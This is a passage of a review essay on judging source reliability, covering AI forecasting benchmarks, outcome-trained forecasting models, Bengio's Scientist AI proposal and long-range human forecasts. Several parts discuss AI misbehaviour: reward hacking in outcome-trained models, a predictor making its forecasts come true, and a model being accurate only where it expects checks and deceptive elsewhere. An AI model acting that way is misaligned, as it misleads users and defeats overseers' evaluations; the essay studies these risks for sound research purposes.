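None of these four studies reports whether training changed how much the model trusted particular sources.

### How good AI forecasters are

The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time, so this was a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

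Individually, professionals still did better than bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The comparison still uses the 2024 human forecasts discussed in Section 3, and the institute acknowledges that it becomes less reliable with time.

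### Good forecasts without good judgment of sources

An accurate forecaster may still be poor at judging sources, because it can do well in other ways, most easily by copying a market price. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price, and *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore outrank most of them without reading any news.

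A model can also do well by knowing base rates, or by judging whether a claim is plausible regardless of who made it. The models in the last section that chose well between two peers barely changed their answers when researchers swapped the peers' records. And when good and bad outlets carry the same story, as they usually do, a forecaster can trust a bad one without forecasting any worse.

A forecaster that relies on market prices loses that information when a question has no market, and one that relies on plausibility will treat a well-written fabrication as true. A Brier score averaged over ordinary questions doesn't reveal these weaknesses, which appear when conditions change.

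### Leaks, rationalisations and shortcuts

Training on past events goes wrong if the model can see the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcomes leaked through the documents from outcomes the model may have read about in its original training. Leaks through documents are especially harmful when a model is learning which sources to trust. If an outlet adds later news to its old pages, the model will be rewarded for believing that outlet and may go on trusting it even when its pages no longer reveal the outcome.

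The questions can also leak their answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. When they trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaks, it became worse at forecasting. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If "Will the minister resign before 2030?" has already resolved, the answer must be yes. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

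Turtel and colleagues also used a language model to remove test questions whose headlines contained later news, but they describe no such check for the training questions. They trained their model on each question only once, because repeated passes made it "learn the future". Chandak and colleagues made five passes, and their model still got better at predicting later events, so the danger seems to depend on the set-up. FutureWorld avoids all these leaks, since the outcomes don't exist when the models make their forecasts.

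A second fault is that the reward depends on the probability, not the reasoning. Bad arguments for a yes-or-no answer will lead to the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces them. Some of the models that Turtel and colleagues trained wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so the researchers added penalties for this and for giving no explanation. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on outcomes alone produced incomplete reasoning and "reward hacking", or earning the reward without doing the task properly. The researchers fixed this by first training the model on examples of reasoning.

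If the writer of a training example knows the outcome, they may rationalise it by crediting whichever source happened to be right. In one experiment, Chandak and colleagues avoided this by taking 10,000 examples from a model whose knowledge ended before the events. But Xu and colleagues warn that coherent reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model produced its forecast, so a model that writes "I discounted the tabloid" may not have done so.

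The third fault is using a publisher's name as a shortcut. If a business paper reports on mergers only when they are nearly certain, a model could learn to treat the paper's name as a sign that a merger will happen, and raise its forecast even when the article is about the deal collapsing. Its forecasts would score well until the paper changed which mergers it covered. Chandak and colleagues wrote their test questions from different outlets than their training questions, which guards against learning one outlet's choice of subjects but doesn't show how the model treats the names on the passages it reads.

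### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed a different way to train a model, in which the model has to infer how reliable each source is. They call the system Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory.

Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so they can learn a widely repeated falsehood as readily as a fact. Scientist AI would first rewrite each statement in its training data in one of two forms. A proven theorem or a direct measurement becomes "X is true". Almost everything else, including claims in scientific papers, becomes "this source said X", with the source and date, which is accurate even if X is false.

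The model must then explain why the source said X. X might be true, or the source might have been mistaken or had a motive to lie. Suppose a ministry says that rebels broke a truce, and the probability that they did was 50% beforehand. If the ministry would say this 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the probability rises only to 54%. If a monitor would say it 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the same statement from the monitor would raise the probability to 90%. The model would have to infer these rates from everything else that the ministry and the monitor have said.

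This is close to truth discovery, with measurements and proofs as the known answers. A user could then ask for the probability that X is true, rather than what people usually say about it.

The proposal's main purpose is safety. Bengio and colleagues want a model that predicts events without trying to influence them, so they forbid any reward that depends on what happens after the model's predictions are used. A forecaster with such a reward could improve its score by making its predictions come true. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio rules out training a model on its own real-world errors as they occur. FutureWorld trains models this way, although small research models that only run searches have little power to affect events. Training on questions that have already resolved doesn't create an incentive to influence events, because forecasts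 can't change those outcomes.

The safety argument has two parts. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, and such predictors should be rare at every level of accuracy. Training that never rewards consequences also has no direct reason to seek them out. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is therefore at most

*C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but they only argue that both numbers are small. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as trusting a bad source because of too little data.

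The case for accuracy holds only if a program labels the data correctly, nobody selected the data to mislead, and the model has a great deal of data and computation. It also requires that a single fact usually explain many people's statements more simply than separate errors or lies do. This last assumption is doubtful when sources copy each other, and copying can mislead this model just as it misleads truth discovery.

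There are other objections:

- Outside mathematics and science, few statements qualify as "X is true", so the model might not learn what the phrase means for politics or history. Bengio and colleagues reply that it gets practice whenever it considers whether a source's claim is true, but they treat this as a premise that needs testing.
- The meaning of "X is true" could drift during training. Bengio says he can't completely rule this out, and suggests checking the model's usage against an ordinary language model's.
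- An attacker could plant false data. Bengio's answer is that a planted web page would count only as something a website said. That protects against false claims, but not against an attacker who gets a claim labelled as a measurement.
- The model might know things that it can't express in words. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves this.

The Scientist AI paper lists what the labelling program must do but doesn't give an algorithm for it. Scientist AI is a reasoned proposal, and until someone builds and tests it, there will be no evidence of how well it would judge real sources.

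### The label-swap test

A fairly simple experiment could show whether training on outcomes teaches a model which sources to trust.

1. Choose outlets that cover the same subjects, and measure each one's reliability from its past claims.
2. Before training, have the model forecast from an article with its real outlet's name, then from the same article with another outlet's name.
3. Train the model on resolved questions that include articles from these outlets.
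4. Repeat the second step with new articles.
5. Compare the effect of swapping the names, before and after training, with the effect that the outlets' reliabilities justify.

A newspaper with 80% reliability has a log-odds weight of 1.39, and a broadcaster with 55% has a weight of 0.20, so swapping the names should move the forecast by 1.19 in log-odds. The table shows how three imaginary models might forecast whether a truce will hold, starting from a 50% chance before they read the article.

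| Model | "It will hold": newspaper / broadcaster | "It will collapse": newspaper / broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | 80% / 55% | 20% / 45% |
| Ignores the name | 68% / 68% | 32% / 32% |
| Uses the name as a shortcut | 75% / 60% | 40% / 25% |

The third model looks almost right on articles that predict success. Its error is clear only on articles that predict collapse, where the newspaper's name should lower the forecast but raises it instead.

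Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is to give some outlets invented names and a reliability that the researchers set, so that the model can't have learned their reputations in earlier training. The other is to train a second copy of the model with the names shuffled among the articles. If swapping the names affects that copy just as much, the first copy didn't learn from the outlets' records.

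A few hundred articles might be enough for the test, because the swap compares two forecasts from the same article, so luck in how events turn out doesn't affect it. Outcomes are still needed for training and for measuring the outlets' reliability.

No study appears to have run this test. Researchers have swapped outlets' names or peers' records in prompts to trained models, but neither method shows whether a model learned an outlet's reliability from how its reports turned out.

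## What happens when questions rarely resolve

Scoring a source's record and training a model on outcomes both need questions that resolve. Outcomes can be missing in four ways:

- Few outcomes. Each question about a ceasefire resolves within thirty days, but a region may have only four ceasefires a year.
- Late outcomes. Someone will be able to check a forecast of the sea level in 2080, but not in time to help anyone who is choosing whom to believe now.
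- Unrepresentative outcomes. A source has a long record, but on questions that are easier, nearer or less important than the one the reader cares about.
- No agreed answer. Each army accuses the other of firing first, and no investigator whom both accept ever rules on it.

When outcomes are few or late, waiting for more of them helps, but often too slowly. If four questions resolve each year, a comparison that needs 500 resolved questions takes 125 years. Multiplicative weights are no quicker, because their guarantee is still almost useless after 20 outcomes, which would take five years to collect.

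A question that is slow to resolve may never resolve at all. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for old long-range forecasts to score, it found that many were too imprecise to judge. It adds that even a precise forecast may become impossible to check, for instance if a government agency stops reliably measuring the forecast quantity.

Unrepresentative outcomes can make a bad source look excellent. Suppose sources forecast whether each of a hundred events will happen within 25 years, and 20 of the events will happen, at a steady rate. After five years, four questions have resolved "yes". None has resolved "no", because an event that hasn't happened yet still could. On those four questions, a calibrated source that always said 20% scores 0.64, while an alarmist who always said 90% gets a better score, 0.01. Once all hundred have resolved, the calibrated source averages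 0.16 and the alarmist 0.65. A scorer can avoid this problem by also asking, from the start, whether each event will happen within five years, since all hundred of those questions will have resolved by then.

### From short questions to long ones

A reader who can't wait for distant outcomes can judge a source by how it did on nearer ones and hope that the skill carries over. It seems to carry over within a year. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But that tournament's questions generally closed in less than a year, so it can't show whether skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

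*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of these questions resolved in 2022. The table compares specialists in each subject with the other forecasters, averaged over the three periods.

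| Subject | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.034 | 23% |
| New nuclear powers | Others | 0.057 | 45% |
| Borders and secessions | Specialists | 0.097 | 24% |
| Borders and secessions | Others | 0.092 | 27% |

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists did, but not changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with longer forecasts on borders. By the fitted trend, extending a forecast from 5 to 25 years added about 0.04 to the Brier score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the nuclear specialists' lead grew as the forecast period lengthened. At 25 years, when one country had acquired nuclear weapons and another hadn't, specialists gave the first a higher probability about 97% of the time,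 compared with 89% for non-specialists.

This is thin evidence that expertise can hold up over 25 years in some subjects. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers depends on three countries. The periods also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests, for example, counted as a "yes" at 5, 10 and 25 years for everyone who forecast in 1997. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They also compared groups, so their results don't show that one person's five-year score predicts that person's 25-year score.

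The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But whoever gives an event the lowest probability always scores best if it doesn't happen. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The specialists' better record also wouldn't help a reader choose between the longer forecasts, because the two groups gave nearly the same ones, 29% and 30% over 50 years and 40% and 42% over a century.

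### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, was designed to connect near outcomes with distant ones. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions concerned the next few years and others the year 2100. The participants had four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

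The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

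Both groups underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasts for a single year seem to have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was right or fairly close on four of five AI benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth. But the forecasters and benchmarks were also different, so the shorter horizon may not explain the better accuracy.

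The correlations between people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, although the organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe. The most accurate forecasters were no more inclined to either side than the least accurate, so a reader can't settle the dispute by following whoever has been right so far.

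The correlations compare short-run accuracy with forecasts for 2100 that nobody can score yet, so they don't show that short-run skill fails to carry over. Individual scores over 38 questions are also noisy, particularly when several questions depend on the same burst of progress in AI, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the next questions resolve and the institute can check whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

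### Trusting whoever agrees

When no questions resolve, people still have to decide whom to believe, and they often fall back on their own opinions. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes judging a source by outcomes from judging it by expectations, which means trusting it more when its claims fit what you already believe. People spontaneously judged sources by expectations in the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018). They changed their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, and the source's reliability also affected how much the claim influenced them.

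Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, analyse a simple model of this by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. A source is either always right or guessing between "yes" and "no" at random. Let *h* be the probability that the listener gives to a claim and *r* the probability that the source is the reliable kind. If the source agrees with the claim, the chance that it is reliable becomes

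*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)/2)

If the source denies the claim, 1 − *h* replaces *h*. Suppose the listener is 80% sure of the claim and thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Agreement raises the source's chance of being reliable to 0.4/0.65 = 0.62, and denial lowers it to 0.1/0.35 = 0.29. The listener also becomes 92% sure of the claim after agreement and 57% sure after denial.

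This reasoning is sound if the listener's 80% confidence is justified. If four in five such beliefs are true, a source that contradicts them is more likely to be guessing. It becomes a problem when the belief is false and the listener never finds out.

Suppose the claim is false. A source that is always right denies it, and a source that is guessing happens to confirm it. The two reports cancel out, so the listener is still 80% sure, but no longer trusts the two sources equally.

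| Source | Chance of being reliable if the claim never resolves | If it resolves as false |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, denied the claim | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Guessing, confirmed the claim | 0.53 | 0 |

An unresolved mistake can lead the listener to another mistake on a separate subject. Suppose the two sources next disagree about something on which the listener has no opinion. The listener will give the guesser's answer a 70% chance of being right. If the first claim had resolved, the listener would have given the reliable source's answer an 83% chance instead.

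Updating step by step makes this worse. If a source confirms the claim twice, a listener who considers both reports together should be 95% sure of it. One who updates after the first report, then uses the higher belief and higher trust as separate starting points for the second, will be 98% sure, because the first report raised both numbers and is partly counted twice.

Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and updated both their beliefs and their trust in the source after each report. Their beliefs ended up about as accurate as those of listeners who always assumed the source was right two thirds of the time. They also couldn't recognise a source that was consistently wrong. Because they started out trusting it slightly, its first false reports shaped their beliefs, and its later ones then seemed to confirm those beliefs. Telling the listeners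 how often such claims are true helped in some cases but left large errors in others.

Conversation can turn these mistakes into lasting disagreement. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated groups of 50 people who received evidence that was right about two thirds of the time and could share their opinions. Groups that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first, but groups with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the groups that adjusted trust had split into opposing camps, where people could treat a statement from the other side as evidence that it was false. None of the simulated people preferred one belief to another, so polarisation doesn't require such a preference. The simulations don't show how common this is among real people, who can sometimes check what they are told.

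Language models may also judge sources by how plausible their claims seem, as the ratings of news sites in Section 7 suggested.

### Earning trust and then spending it

A source can also be right about almost everything that readers check and wrong when it matters most. A newsletter might answer 100 minor questions about a country's politics and get 95 right. With the prior for comparable outlets from Section 3, its estimated reliability would be 107/120 = 0.89. It might then assure readers that the country's currency is safe while its owner sells his own holdings.

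If the currency collapses, the estimate falls only to 107/121 = 0.88, because a hit rate counts the collapse as one miss among 101 claims. Readers can still lose a lot of money. Someone who followed the newsletter and bet $10 at even odds on each minor question would have won $900. If they also put $2,000 into the currency and lost it, trusting the newsletter would have cost them $1,100 overall, despite its excellent record.

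Lying is more profitable when readers are less likely to find out. Suppose trust earns the newsletter one unit of income per question, and after each question there is a 95% chance of another. The newsletter can then expect to earn 0.95/0.05 = 19 more units from future questions. If readers always discover a lie and then leave, lying is profitable only when it brings in more than 19 units. If only one important question in ten ever resolves, the expected loss falls to 1.9 units, and lying is profitable whenever it brings in more than that.

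A source can do the same damage without planning to, because skill at easy questions may not extend to hard ones. If an AI model can tell which of its answers someone will check, it could also be accurate on those and careless or deceptive on the rest.

Readers can weight each past claim by how much depended on it, but important claims are usually rare, so the resulting record is short. Organisations can investigate a random sample of important claims without announcing which ones. If they investigated half of the newsletter's important claims and always found the truth, its expected loss from a lie would rise to 9.5 units. Even when no investigation can settle a claim, readers can limit the damage by refusing to let any single source decide a large bet, however good its record.

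### Nearer indicator questions

If an important question won't resolve for decades, people can look for a related one that will resolve soon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried this. The concerned side gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical side gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

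An indicator can change people's minds without showing who was right. Suppose both sides give some indicator a 50% chance. The concerned side thinks a catastrophe has a 30% chance if the indicator occurs and a 10% chance if it doesn't, while the sceptics say 0.2% and 0.04%, so the two sides start at 20% and 0.12% overall. If the indicator occurs, both sides become more worried and the gap between them grows, but they get the same Brier score. That score measures how well they predicted the indicator, not how well they understand its link to catastrophe.

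Indicators are more useful when the two sides make different predictions about them. The persuasion tournament had four resolved questions about AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. On each, the experts gave what happened a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but only if the questions were independent, and one general surge in AI could explain all four results. Odds that high would still mainly be evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI progress better, and they could be wrong about whether that progress leads to catastrophe.

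### Pooling across sources

When each source has only a few outcomes, a reader can pool them with outcomes from comparable sources. If fifty outlets have four outcomes each, all from separate questions, the 200 outcomes are enough to estimate the outlets' average reliability to within about seven percentage points. If all fifty answered the same four questions, there are really only four outcomes to learn from. Even with separate questions, pooling reveals little about which outlet is best, because with a prior worth twenty outcomes, an outlet's own four get only a sixth of the weight in its estimate.

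A reader can also combine forecasts instead of choosing between sources. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, combining helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. But combining doesn't protect against an error that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating AI. Reciprocal and surrogate scoring have the same weakness.

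### Consistency checks

Forecasts can contradict each other before anything resolves. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 40% chance of holding, and elections a 70% chance of following if it holds, the chance that both happen should be 28%. If the forecaster instead gives that combined outcome a 40% chance, at least one of the three estimates must be wrong, whatever happens.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind on eight language models, with various prompts. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the profit is

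−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The trader's gain is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give the trader about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give the trader 0.057 because errors near certainty count for more.

The researchers then compared the models' contradictions with their Brier scores on resolved questions. In the table, a high correlation means models with smaller contradictions tended to be more accurate.

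| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of two events equals the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

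The rules about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but some of the others barely did. Part of the relationship exists because better models both forecast better and contradict themselves less. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so the ten rules together were only slightly more informative than that exam. (A second way of measuring contradictions gave higher combined figures of 0.85 and 0.66.) The best rule's correlation may also be overstated, because it was the highest of ten. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

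Consistency stops being useful evidence if forecasters aim for it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent under other rules. A forecaster can also satisfy several rules by answering 50% to every question. The checks are therefore best for screening sources that haven't prepared for them. The researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency also predicts accuracy over several years.

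People's long-range forecasts allow a similar check. Someone who thinks nuclear war has an independent 1% chance each year should give it a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance over a century. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists in their study were more accurate partly because their forecasts for different periods were more consistent with each other. But the difference in consistency between specialists and others was not statistically significant.

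### Wider uncertainty and declining to rank

A reader can also give short-range results less weight when estimating a source's reliability on long-range questions. Suppose a source got 80 of 100 short-range questions right, and the prior is again 12 hits and 8 misses. Counting the short-range results in full gives an estimate of 92/120 = 0.77. Counting each as a tenth of a result gives 20/30 = 0.67, with a wider interval. Nobody knows the right fraction. It probably varies by subject, since accuracy fell much faster on questions about borders than on questions about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

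Sometimes the reader shouldn't rank the sources. If one source got three of its four resolved questions right and another got one of its four, shrinkage gives them reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.54. The chance that the first is better is only about 73%, so weighting them almost equally is reasonable. A published ranking of such sources would present differences that are mostly due to luck as differences in skill.

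People can't decide what to do from a wide interval alone, and some decisions can't wait for better evidence. In those cases, it may be easier to find a choice that works reasonably well whichever source is right. A town that can't tell which expert to believe about the sea level in 2080 could build a moderate wall now, on foundations strong enough to support a taller one later.
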